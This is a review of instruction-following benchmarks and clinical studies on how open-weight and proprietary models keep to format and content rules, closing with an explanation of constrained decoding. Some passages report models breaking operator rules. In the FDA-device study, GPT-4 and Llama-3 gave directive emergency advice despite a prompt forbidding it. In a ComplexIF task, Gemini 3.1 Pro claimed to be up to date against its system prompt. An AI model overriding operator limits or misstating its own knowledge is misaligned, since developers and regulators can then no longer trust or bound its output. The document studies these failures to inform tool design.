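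ComplexIF, from November 2026, tests whether models follow constraints that appear at different points in a conversation. Xu and colleagues tested five proprietary and nine open-weight models. The half of the benchmark checked by a program has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three constraints and four to ten user messages, and only the final answer counts.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of these tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 36.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 31.5%. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 28.8%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (26.2%) and Sonnet 4.5 (25.6%).

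On the half that LLM judges grade, the five proprietary models scored 70 to 77% and the nine open-weight models scored 53 to 65%. These tasks cover tone, persona and scope, among other things, and are closer to a clinical prompt's content constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 came first. It had also generated the tasks and was one of the three judges, but GPT-5.5 ranked it first too. The result is weak evidence about the strongest open-weight models, because the largest one tested had 120 billion weights, while DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion.

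The leading model on each half still failed in ways that the other half would not reveal. One prompt asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence begins the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", which the checking program rejected. In another task, the system prompt limited the model's knowledge to early 2023 and told it to admit this if asked about later trends. When asked about June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented its advice as up to date. A clinical tool would make a similar mistake if it was required to admit when a letter lacked some information but supplied the information itself.

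Stronger models were rarely better at handling extra constraints. The Claude and open-weight models passed 16 to 41% of tasks with one constraint, and with three constraints their pass rates fell to roughly a third of that, however high they started. The two Gemini models' rates fell to about half. Pass rates fell only because models had to meet more constraints at once, since they satisfied 33 to 40% of individual constraints regardless of how many a task had. Developers can therefore improve results somewhat with any model by deleting rules that the tool doesn't need.

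Conversation length made no measurable difference between four and ten user messages. Models also followed constraints from the first message as often as those given just before the final answer. Adherence may still fall in much longer conversations. Xu and colleagues cite SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations, in which accuracy fell as the conversation grew. This could affect a tool that interviews patients, but not one that reads one letter at a time.

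Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, higher than every proprietary model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. The main ranking therefore understates how well the open-weight models can perform, because most of them ran with reasoning off while the proprietary models had it on. Reasoning also lengthened the average Qwen3.5 response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

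FireBench's results are less favourable to reasoning. In all three pairs of models that Zhang and colleagues compared, the reasoning version scored higher overall, with the largest gains in sorting tables, but lower on format. The format difference was only one or two points for GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2, but Qwen3 235B scored 39.9% with reasoning and 65.6% without. The two Qwen3 versions are separate releases, so differences in training may explain the gap. ComplexIF isolates the effect of reasoning better because it switched reasoning on and off within the same model. However, its constraints are mostly about precise wording and counts, while FireBench's are about notation, so a developer would need to try both settings on the actual prompt.

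### Failures on particular constraints

An average score can hide a constraint that a model almost never follows. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, built a test called MOSAIC to measure compliance with each constraint separately. Its 4,000 prompts ask for marketing emails, product reviews, internal memos or answers for a help page. Each has one to 20 constraints from a list of 21. The table shows the percentage of cases in which six of the seven models tested followed some of these constraints.

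| Constraint | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond in JSON | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Use lists with dashes only | 97 | 99 | 34 | 7 | 42 | 66 |
| Keep paragraphs short | 87 | 88 | 62 | 87 | 64 | 82 |
| Avoid given words | 82 | 81 | 91 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Use a placeholder for the name | 85 | 84 | 94 | 87 | 100 | 99 |
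| Reach a set level of readability | 77 | 81 | 68 | 42 | 54 | 60 |

No single ranking of these models would suit every tool, because their order changed with the instruction. The two Llama models nearly always produced lists with dashes and DeepSeek-R1 8B almost never did, but DeepSeek-R1 8B was better than either at avoiding forbidden words. Both proprietary models often failed on the lists but were close to perfect on forbidden words and the name placeholder.

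The 7% comes from a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights, which Purpura and colleagues ran in a compressed form that stores each weight in about 4 bits. The result should not count against DeepSeek's models in general. They ran Qwen3 8B the same way. They also scored generously, counting an answer as obeying a constraint if it was at least half compliant.

The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were also more likely to follow constraints near the start of the list, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude were more likely to follow those near the end. Moving the ban on new diagnoses to the end of a prompt could therefore make one model more likely to follow it and another less likely. Some pairs of constraints also conflicted. In nearly all the models, answers that used the required keywords were less likely to reach the readability target. A patient letter that must be simple but include certain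 medical terms might run into the same conflict.

Some of these differences come from habits learned in training, such as the preference for familiar brackets that FireBench found in GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. To study habits more directly, Gao and colleagues first recorded how each model answered a question with no formatting rules, then separated constraints that this answer already met from those that required a change. Given one constraint at a time, Qwen3.6-27B followed 91% of those its answer already met and 87% of those that required a change.

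Models also had trouble making formatting changes consistently. Gao and colleagues asked for the same change in several versions of a request and counted how often a model made it in all of them. Kimi K3, the best model, succeeded with 80% of single changes but only 50% of sets of three changes. A clinic that sees a model leave out bullet points when asked in a few trials can't assume that it always will.

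A short general reminder can improve instruction following. Gao and colleagues added one to every instruction for Qwen3.5-9B, telling it to identify all the constraints, plan a minimal structure, avoid unrequested content, and check its answer. The share of answers that met all three constraints rose from 52.8% to 65.2%, a gain larger than many of the differences between models.

Models produce common formats more reliably than rare ones. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), 43 of the 44 models produced a JSON wrapper at least 90% of the time when asked, but only 37 did so for YAML, another notation for labelled data. A developer who can choose the format can avoid some of the differences between models by using JSON.

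Other constraints are hard for every model. The constraint types that were hardest for one model in ComplexIF were usually hard for the rest. One constraint required a story of 26 sentences beginning with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed all of their combined 369 attempts, and the other two, both Gemini models, succeeded in 6 of 62.

In LIFT-Bench, Kimi K3 scored 0.98 on constraints about code examples, while other leading models scored 0.73 to 0.83. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell behind on lists and tables. Verma found similar differences with JSON schemas, where models with overlapping failure rates fell into four groups by their most common fault. In one case, a GPT-5.6 model had to create an identifier starting with a letter for a place whose name was a street address. It returned "888_7th_avenue", which matches the name but starts with a digit. Instructing that model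 not to use code fences would not fix this fault.

### Licence, size, generation and training

Publishing a model's weights does not change what it generates, so the licence itself cannot make a model worse at following instructions. Open-weight and proprietary models can still differ on average because their developers make different choices about size and training.

Size explains much of the gap from 2024. On the half of ComplexIF that is checked by a program, Qwen3.5 scored 14.8% with 4 billion weights and 22.2% with 27 billion. Vendors do not publish the size of most proprietary models, but their cheaper models, which are probably smaller, show a similar drop. In LIFT-Bench, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored no higher than Qwen3-32B. Verma's test had three steps and each failure led to a retry, so a run with no failures took three outputs. Claude Opus 4.8 needed 3.04 outputs on average,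 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 7.96.

But larger models are not always better. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B scored nearly the same on most of MOSAIC's constraints. In ComplexIF, Qwen3 32B scored 11.9%, less than the much smaller Qwen3.5 4B from the next generation. Qwen3.6 27B also beat Qwen3.5 27B by more than six points with about the same number of weights.

Newer generations do not always score higher either. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4.1 on FireBench's format category. In LIFT-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8.

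The clearest evidence for the effect of training comes from GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models that share a base model and differ only in the further training that turns it into a chat model. In LIFT-Bench, GLM-5.2 scored 0.82 overall and GLM-5.3 scored 0.73. With an outline, both scored 0.86, but without one, GLM-5.2 scored 0.78 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.60. This difference of 0.18 is larger than the 0.12 gap between the best open-weight and the best proprietary model on the same tasks. Training aimed at other abilities could have caused the lower score, but Goldstein and colleagues did not investigate this.

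The results suggest that training and size affect instruction following more than licence does. Licence still matters indirectly to a clinic that wants to run a model on its own computers. The open-weight models at the top of LIFT-Bench are far too large for an ordinary hospital server, so the relevant scores are those of smaller models like Qwen3.6 27B. It matched the two Claude Sonnet models in the program-checked half of ComplexIF but trailed them by six to eight points in the judged half.

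### The newest models

FireBench, LIFT-Bench, ComplexIF, ReFormBench and MOSAIC have no scores for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models. The newest proprietary models in these tests are from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 generations. Scores for newer models may appear first on IFBench, which Artificial Analysis lists in *All evaluations* as one of the tests it runs.

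Proprietary models have a clear lead in a test from a neighbouring field that does include some of the newest models. *NIBench* (2026) gave 19 models 56 brain-scan analysis tasks and measured whether they carried out the analysis correctly. With a written protocol, the 11 proprietary models scored between 0.935 and 0.994, and the eight open-weight models, which ran on local computers, scored between 0.497 and 0.845. Without the protocol, scores fell by an average of 0.09 for the proprietary models and 0.38 for the open-weight ones. The smallest drops were about 0.05 each, for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

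This lead does not contradict the LIFT-Bench results, because *NIBench* measures technical skill as well as instruction following. Its best open-weight model under the protocol also had only 122 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The detailed protocol roughly halved the gap between the best proprietary and the best open-weight model, from 0.29 to 0.15. A clinic with a local model may therefore benefit more from writing out each step of a task than a clinic with a leading proprietary model would.

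## How well do models keep to format and content rules in clinical tasks?

Studies of clinical tasks usually score whether a model's answer was right. Few count format errors separately, so a low score can reflect bad formatting, clinical error or both. Many researchers also enforce or repair the format before scoring.

### Answering with a single letter

*OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 open-weight models on 326,100 multiple-choice questions, almost all in Chinese and mostly from licensing and specialist exams for doctors. The models had to return only the letter of their answer, from A to E.

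| Models | Replies with only the letter |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 family | 99.2% |
| QWQ and Phi4-Reasoning | 98.7% |
| ExaOne-Deep and Magistral | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | 94.7% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 93.2% |
| Gemma | 91.8% |
| Models under 3 billion parameters | 87.3% |

The required format is about as simple as possible, since the answer is one character long and every prompt included five worked examples. Even so, a clinic that sent 200 letters a week to one of the smallest models would get about 25 replies that its software could not use directly, compared with one or two from a DeepSeek-R1 model.

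Following the format did not indicate medical knowledge. The Llama models usually returned a single letter but averaged only 35.1% correct answers, while the DeepSeek-R1 family averaged 68.9%.

The compliance rates may be inexact. The prompt told models to reason before giving the letter, but its examples showed a letter followed by an explanation, so it is unclear how much extra text a reply could contain and still count as compliant. When a reply contained more than a letter, a program searched it for a phrase such as "The answer is B". If it found none, it took the first option letter in the text. A model that ruled out A and then chose C could therefore be scored as answering A. A clinical tool with a similar fallback could enter a wrong value in a patient's record because of an otherwise harmless formatting fault.

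Bi and colleagues tested no proprietary models. In Roberts's rheumatology triage test, every output contained a readable category, which suggests that recent models rarely fail to pick one value from a short list.

### Filling in a record

*BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) found that rules in the same prompt can interfere with each other. The team wanted a model to turn patients' long questions into clinical questions of at most 15 words, in JSON with a single field. Successive prompts added rules to keep the exact medical terms, leave misspellings uncorrected, include medicines and body parts, and write one continuous sentence. With all these rules in one prompt, the model sometimes ignored some of them or left out key terms. The team then split the work into two steps, first extracting the important information and then writing the question.

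Danhauser, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to extract information from pediatric clinical reports*, tested nine models on 100 fictitious German letters about children in hospital. Each model had to return JSON with details such as the child's weight, age and symptoms, and whether the child had an infectious disease. Software constrained the output to a schema. Any output that was still unreadable counted as wrong in every category.

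Llama3-Med42, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with further training on medical material, sometimes returned invalid JSON despite the schema (the next section explains the limits of schema enforcement). It scored 74.5 out of 100 overall, close to models with 8 billion parameters, while the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B scored 82.8. Danhauser and colleagues suggest catastrophic forgetting as the cause, in which a model loses an old skill while learning something new.

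Med42 got 89.8% of body weights right, and an unreadable output always counted as a wrong weight, so at most about one in ten of its outputs was unreadable. If Llama-3.1-70B had lost a tenth of its outputs, its score for listing symptoms would have fallen from 61.0 to about 55. Med42 scored 44.9, so it probably also made more content errors than Llama-3.1-70B.

It is less certain that the medical training caused the problem. Med42 derives from Llama 3, whereas the general model in the comparison was the newer Llama 3.1. Meditron3-8B, another medical model, scored within two points of Llama-3.1-8B. But Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) write in *ClinFusion* that specialised training often weakens instruction following in medical models that read images. They built a test, MedIF-Bench, that checks only whether replies have the prescribed format. A clinic that needs structured output should not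 assume that a medical model will be better at it than a general one.

The children's letters also show that task design can affect the gap between models. One question was whether a child could join a study for two- to five-year-olds with an infection. When the models answered this directly, Llama-3.1-70B scored 81.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.1. When software combined each model's separate answers about age and infection, Llama scored 97.5 and GPT-4o scored 97.6. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-32B scored slightly lower with this second method.

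### Copying findings from radiology reports

Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, used a much larger set of real documents, consisting of 2,923 reports of CT scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). In May 2025 they had 18 open-weight models and four GPT-4 variants copy 14 fields from each report into a schema with fixed values. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values that the model found.

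| Model | Weights | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10b | open | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | proprietary | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | open | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8b | open | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | proprietary | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | proprietary | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-0.6b | open | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5b | open | 0.65 |

The best open-weight models matched the best GPT-4 variants, and an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters beat the smallest GPT-4 variant. Eight radiologists scored 0.92 as a group on the same task. But the task was fairly easy, because doctors had written the reports with a template and most of the text already used the permitted values. All the reports also came from one hospital network.

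The template also let Fink and colleagues use a language model for only a small part of the work, so the choice of model hardly mattered. A simple program that looked for exact matches could label all but about 2% of the fields. When they passed only the remaining fields to a language model, the median F1 rose to 0.99 for both open-weight and proprietary models.

The most common remaining error was choosing a specific value when the report did not clearly support one. Two radiologists had found no clear match to any permitted value in 122 fields, but the models often chose one anyway. These outputs all pass a schema check because their format is valid. In the referral tool, the same error would be a confident "routine" for a letter with too little information to judge urgency.

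*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that require more judgment. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the study tested 24 open-weight and 20 proprietary models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,173 Chinese reports from three hospitals. It measured clinical accuracy but did not report format failures.

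On average, proprietary and open-weight models did about equally well at four of the seven tasks: finding basic errors in a report, finding contradictions between its findings and its conclusion, assessing response to treatment, and recommending follow-up. The proprietary models were 8 to 10 percentage points better at the other three: classifying non-standard terms in a report, assigning a BI-RADS category from one type of ultrasound, and assigning one from several types. BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is.

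Most terminology errors occurred when models detected a problem but put it in the wrong category. Errors in BI-RADS categories could do more harm. With one type of ultrasound, models more often rated findings as too suspicious, which may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. With several types of ultrasound, they more often rated findings as not suspicious enough, which may delay a needed biopsy.

On a subset of 210 cases, doctors did better than the models at both BI-RADS tasks and at finding basic errors and contradictions. For treatment response and follow-up advice, experts who did not know which answers came from models rated the models' answers higher than the doctors' answers. Every report in the first three tasks contained exactly one known error, so those tasks cannot show how often a model would flag an error in a correct report.

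### Turning notes into FHIR records

Hospitals exchange much of their data in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that divides a record into "resources" such as Patient, Encounter and Observation. Each resource has its own fields, often nested several levels deep, so a FHIR record is a much harder format than the referral tool's five fields.

Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, conclude that proprietary models tend to follow prescribed formats more closely than open-weight models, but that every model falls well short when converting clinical notes to FHIR. The first conclusion relies heavily on FoFo's 2024 results for small open models, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

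The second comes from *Using a Diverse Test Suite to Assess Large Language Models* (Idrissi-Yaghir, Arzideh and colleagues, 2025). They used GPT-4o to write 150 notes from existing synthetic FHIR records, then asked models to reconstruct the records from the notes. The prompt required valid JSON without comments, a Bundle (a container for other resources) as the first resource, and a code fence around the whole output.

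A program scored each output by breaking it into pairs such as "Patient.name.given: John" and comparing them with the pairs in the original record. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores ranged from 0.04 for the open model OLMo to 0.36 for GPT-4.5-preview. Missing facts, invented facts and facts in the wrong field lowered the score, but common JSON errors such as stray commas did not, because the program repaired them first. A perfect score was probably impossible, because a readable note tends to leave out some of the record's identifiers and codes.

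Recognising a correct FHIR record is evidently much easier for the models than building one from prose, so lack of knowledge about the standard was not the main difficulty. When shown a resource with its type removed, GPT-4o scored 0.999 at identifying the type, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.914. Both answered 94% of general multiple-choice questions about FHIR correctly.

Dividing the work into steps may help here too. In *Infherno*, Frei, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) built an agent for the task, meaning a model that works in steps and uses other software. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in their tests, and the system was competitive with a human baseline. They still found it hard to establish the correct record because notes are often ambiguous.

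Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data*, tested whether models could match 65 columns from an intensive-care database to the right FHIR fields, a narrower task that avoids free text. With full descriptions of the database, GPT-4o matched 81% and Llama 3.3 70B matched 70%. The scoring was generous, because a model could propose three fields and needed only one to be right.

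Most of the remaining errors concerned meaning. For example, the column for a patient's arrival on a ward belongs in "Encounter.location.period.start". "Encounter.location.period.end" is also a real FHIR field and holds a time in the same format. If a model chose it instead, the record would pass a format check but give the arrival time as the time the patient left the ward.

### Tool calls and longer procedures

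An agent uses other software through tool calls, which are short pieces of structured text that name a program and supply the values it needs. A tool call must follow a strict format, because the program can't run if a value is missing or malformed.

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on 20 simulated cancer cases. The agent could measure tumours on scans, predict mutations from tissue images, search medical databases and use a calculator. Solving all the cases took 64 tool calls.

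| Model | Successful | Failed | Never made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56 | 0 | 8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 | 27 | 12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 32 | 27 |

Llama-3 and Mixtral often chose the right tool but supplied wrong or incomplete values, which crashed the program. Llama-3 also made 62 unnecessary tool calls that failed, including calculations on meaningless numbers and measurements of tumours in places where the patient had none. Ferber and colleagues therefore continued with GPT-4 alone, so their clinical results apply only to that model.

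These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but it does show that correctly formatted output can still be medically wrong. None of GPT-4's 64 required calls failed because of formatting, but four experts who rated the 245 paragraphs of its answers found 16 wrong and a further 6 harmful.

The closest evidence for 2026 comes from *NIBench*, the test of brain-scan analysis from the previous section. It covers research rather than patient care, but the agents had to follow long technical instructions. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, fully solved 55 of the 56 tasks when given the written protocol.

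The proprietary models' lead grew when the researchers withheld the protocol, especially on multistep tasks, where one wrong choice can make all the later steps wrong. Without the protocol, the three best open-weight models lost an average of 0.61 points (out of 1) on multistep tasks, but only 0.14 on tasks that needed a single tool.

Twelve of the tasks included unusable data, such as corrupted images. The instructions for every task required the agent to report such problems and never fabricate a result. A clinical tool needs a similar content rule for when a letter lacks some information.

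The test's software, as well as the modest size of the open-weight models, may have widened the gap. All the agents ran on a system built with Anthropic's developer tools, which could favour Claude, though GPT models also did well. Each model attempted each task only once under each condition, so small differences between models mean little.

*NIBench* scored obedience separately from the result by checking whether an agent had read the required instructions and avoided forbidden commands. An agent could produce a correct analysis and still score badly for obedience. A clinic that needs an audit trail would care about both scores.

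### Rules about what a tool may say

A content rule can be much harder to keep than a format, especially when it conflicts with what seems best for the patient. In the US, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software that advises doctors as medical devices. Under FDA guidance at the time, software counted as a device if it gave a specific instruction about diagnosis or treatment, or advised on an emergency in which the doctor had no time to check its reasoning.

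*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether a prompt could keep GPT-4 and Llama-3 on the permitted side of this line, using versions from May and October 2024. The prompt explained that the model was not an authorised device, so it could support a health professional's judgment but must not direct it, especially in an emergency.

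Each conversation began with a question about preventive care, followed by an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, a stroke or an opioid overdose. In the last message, a "desperate intern" begged for help. The researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times with each model.

Both models kept to the rule in their final answers about preventive care. In the emergencies, GPT-4 broke it in every reply and Llama-3 in 52%. A longer prompt with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change these overall rates. In replies to the intern, however, it lowered GPT-4's violation rate from 80% to 68% but raised Llama-3's from 36% to 76%.

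Llama-3's good behaviour on preventive care may have come from a separate filter on the website rather than from the model. In four conversations, the model began to give specific advice, but the advice then disappeared from the screen and an apology replaced it. A clinic that downloaded the weights would not get such a filter.

All the advice was clinically appropriate, even though it broke the developer's rule. For an opioid overdose, GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services and giving naloxone, a drug that reverses the overdose. This is the opposite of a well-formed record with a wrong diagnosis. Many people would want a tool to break the rule in such a case, but the developer would still have a product that acts as an unauthorised medical device. The developer would have learned this only by testing emergencies, because the ordinary questions raised no problem.

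The exact rates probably do not apply to a tool built today. The models tested are old, and Weissman and colleagues typed their rules into public chat services as ordinary messages. A developer would put the rules in the system prompt, where they have a stronger effect. Models also do better on general tests. GPT-4.1, for example, rarely broke FireBench's bans on particular content, but those prompts covered business tasks in which no life was at risk.

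In 2026, *MedXIAOHE*, which describes a medical model trained on combinations of clinical instructions, still listed broken prohibitions among the safety risks of existing models. A patient-facing tool can also follow every rule and be of little use, so *Format Inertia* (2025) gives models that interview patients before an appointment separate scores for the format of each question and for whether it brings out new information needed for a diagnosis.

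### Where open-weight and proprietary models differ

The table compares proprietary and open-weight models on clinical and related tasks. The breast ultrasound figures are averages for each type, and the others are for the best model of each type.

| Task | Study | Open-weight | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fields from CT reports (F1) | Fink and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Follow-up advice after breast ultrasound (rating out of 5) | Cheng and colleagues | 4.31 | 4.30 |
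| Extracting facts from children's letters (out of 100) | Danhauser and colleagues | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| BI-RADS category from several types of ultrasound | Cheng and colleagues | 61% | 72% |
| Matching database columns to FHIR | Riquelme-Tornel and colleagues | 70% | 81% |
| Brain-scan analysis with a protocol (out of 1) | *NIBench* | 0.845 | 0.994 |
| Brain-scan analysis without a protocol (out of 1) | *NIBench* | 0.658 | 0.949 |
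| Tool calls in cancer cases | Ferber and colleagues | 39% | 88% |

The gap is smallest where the answer is already in the text and the schema leaves few choices, and larger where the model has to apply specialist categories or carry out many steps without help. Guidance had the same effect in the FHIR matching study as in the brain-scan test. When the researchers removed the descriptions of the database tables, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 73–77%, depending on the temperature setting, and Llama's fell to 54–58%.

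In most rows, the models differ in more than licence. The cancer and FHIR studies used old models, and the brain-scan test compared medium-sized local models with the best proprietary ones. The breast ultrasound study is the fairest comparison, because it included large, recent open-weight models and ran them through cloud services. Proprietary models led by about ten points at most in that study, and had no clear lead on four of the seven tasks. A clinic that runs a smaller model on its own computers may see a larger gap.

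The cancer study is the only one in which much of the gap is clearly due to format, since many of the open models' calls failed because of bad values. In the ultrasound and FHIR studies, the weaker models mostly chose the wrong category or field, and enforcing a schema would not correct those errors.

Even the newest proprietary models can make many errors of judgment. In another part of *NIBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had to decide whether patient data supported 36 claims about Alzheimer's disease. Their code reproduced every reported number in all 18 runs, but each model disagreed with the experts in 29 of its 108 verdicts. Claude's errors were more often overconfident, with 18 firm verdicts where the experts found the evidence insufficient. GPT-6 Astra was more often too cautious, and in 22 cases it withheld a conclusion that the experts thought justified.

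## How far can software guarantee the format that a prompt asks for?

Software can guarantee nearly all of an output's syntax but very little of its content. With the right settings, every completed record is valid JSON with the required fields and only permitted values, though their accuracy still depends on the model. The two main methods are constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens during generation, and validation and repair, which checks the finished output and asks the model to correct any errors.

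### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could generate next. Constrained decoding changes these probabilities before the choice:

1. A program works out the set A of tokens that would keep the output a valid beginning of a record that fits the schema.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model gave token t the probability p(t), the new probability is p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over A).
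4. The software picks a token using the new probabilities, adds it to the output and starts again.

The referral tool's output has to start with an opening brace, so it can't begin with a polite opening or a code fence. At the urgency field, A contains only tokens that can start "routine", "urgent" or "emergency". The table shows invented probabilities for two referral letters, one with a clear answer and one with too little information to judge. It treats each value as a single token. If "emergency" took two, the program would repeat the steps for the second.

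| Next token | Clear letter, before | Clear letter, after | Vague letter, before | Vague letter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| unclear | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| routine | 15% | 30% | 6% | 60% |
| urgent | 30% | 60% | 3% | 30% |
| emergency | 5% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

For the clear letter, enforcement removes "soon" and doubles the chance of the right answer, "urgent". Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that, with the same prompt and prior reasoning, enforcement can't make the right answer less likely if the schema permits it. The answer's probability becomes P / Z, where P is its original probability and Z is the product of the sums over A at each step, which is never more than 1.

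### What it cannot do

The vague letter doesn't meet that condition, because the right answer, "unclear", isn't on the list. The tool will probably return "routine", even though the model gave that value only a 6% chance, and nothing in the record shows this. The developer can prevent this error by adding "unclear" to the list and sending letters with that label to a person.

Blocking a token can also change a value. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" in a number field. JSON numbers can't contain commas, so the program blocks the comma, and the model may add another zero and produce 890000. This is compatible with the proof, which already counts "89,000" as wrong because software can't read it. In a clinic, though, a parsing error is safer than a number that is ten times too large.

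Constrained decoding can't enforce the ban on new diagnoses either, because the schema describes a diagnosis only as text. A developer could generate a new schema for each letter that allows only the diagnoses in that letter, but some other program or person would have to find them first. The list would also put patient data in the schema, which Anthropic's *Structured outputs* forbids because the company stores schemas for up to 24 hours without the protections it gives to prompts and responses.

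An output that reaches the length limit is cut off, often before its closing brace. A model may also refuse a request for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes returning the refusal in a separate field that a program can check. Anthropic returns a refusal with the same status code as a successful request, so the tool needs to check the stop reason before it uses the text.

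### Vendors and schemas

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* offers schema enforcement on models from GPT-4o onwards. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees only valid JSON, so it would still accept "soon". Anthropic offers enforcement on models from the Claude 4.5 generation onwards, and Google offers it for Gemini. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* covers several Claude models. On Amazon's Bedrock, however, enforcement for Claude works only through an older connection and only for five models, the newest of which are Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A clinic could therefore lose enforcement by moving to another cloud, even if it keeps the same vendor.

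For open-weight models, developers can use free software such as Guidance, Outlines, and XGrammar, or the servers llama.cpp and vLLM. Geng and colleagues tested four of these tools and two vendors' services on thousands of real schemas in January 2025. For three of the sets of schemas, the table gives the percentage for which each tool or service produced a valid output.

| Software | Function calls | 10–30 fields | 100–500 fields |
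|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 90 | 65 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 86 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 75 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 79 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 59 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 29 | 9 |
| Gemini | 86 | 7 | under 1% of schemas supported |

The vendors scored low mainly because they rejected most complex schemas. When OpenAI accepted a schema, the output was valid at least 92% of the time in each of the eight sets, and 100% of the time in five of them. Outlines often exceeded the test's limits of 40 seconds to prepare a schema and 40 seconds to generate the output. The free tools all ran a small Llama model, so their scores are not directly comparable with the vendors'. The benchmark comes from the Guidance project, whose own software did best, but anyone can rerun it.

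Software can also accept a schema without enforcing all of it. In a separate test of 45 groups of schema features, XGrammar rejected schemas in three groups but let invalid outputs through in 38. Guidance rejected schemas in 25 groups and let invalid outputs through in one. Developers will notice a rejected schema during development, but they might not notice an ignored rule until a bad record arrives. They should therefore validate the finished output against the full schema even when enforcement is on.

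Some of this software has probably improved since, but vendors still support different schema features. Anthropic doesn't support numeric ranges or limits on text length, so it can't enforce an age between 0 and 120 or the referral summary's 60-word limit. It also doesn't support schemas that refer to themselves, though OpenAI does. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields across a request, which a detailed FHIR record could easily exceed. It doesn't guarantee capitalisation either, so "urgent review" might come back as "urgent Review" and fail an exact comparison. The referral tool's five fields and one-word urgency values avoid most of these problems.

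### Does a strict format make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started this dispute by comparing free text with JSON and other formats on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Scores on reasoning tasks often fell when the models had to follow a format, and stricter formats generally lowered them more. One cause was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

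The same study found that a strict format could help with classification. On a medical test with 49 possible diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored much higher in JSON mode, perhaps because the format ruled out answers that weren't on the list. Tam and colleagues also tried OpenAI's newer schema enforcement with GPT-4o-mini. The model scored 91.7% on school mathematics with the schema, down from 94.6% in free text. Its score also fell by one point on tracking shuffled objects, but rose by three points on the letter puzzle.

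Will Kurt of dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied that the losses came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then reran the three reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. All four free tools matched unconstrained generation or beat it by up to about four points.

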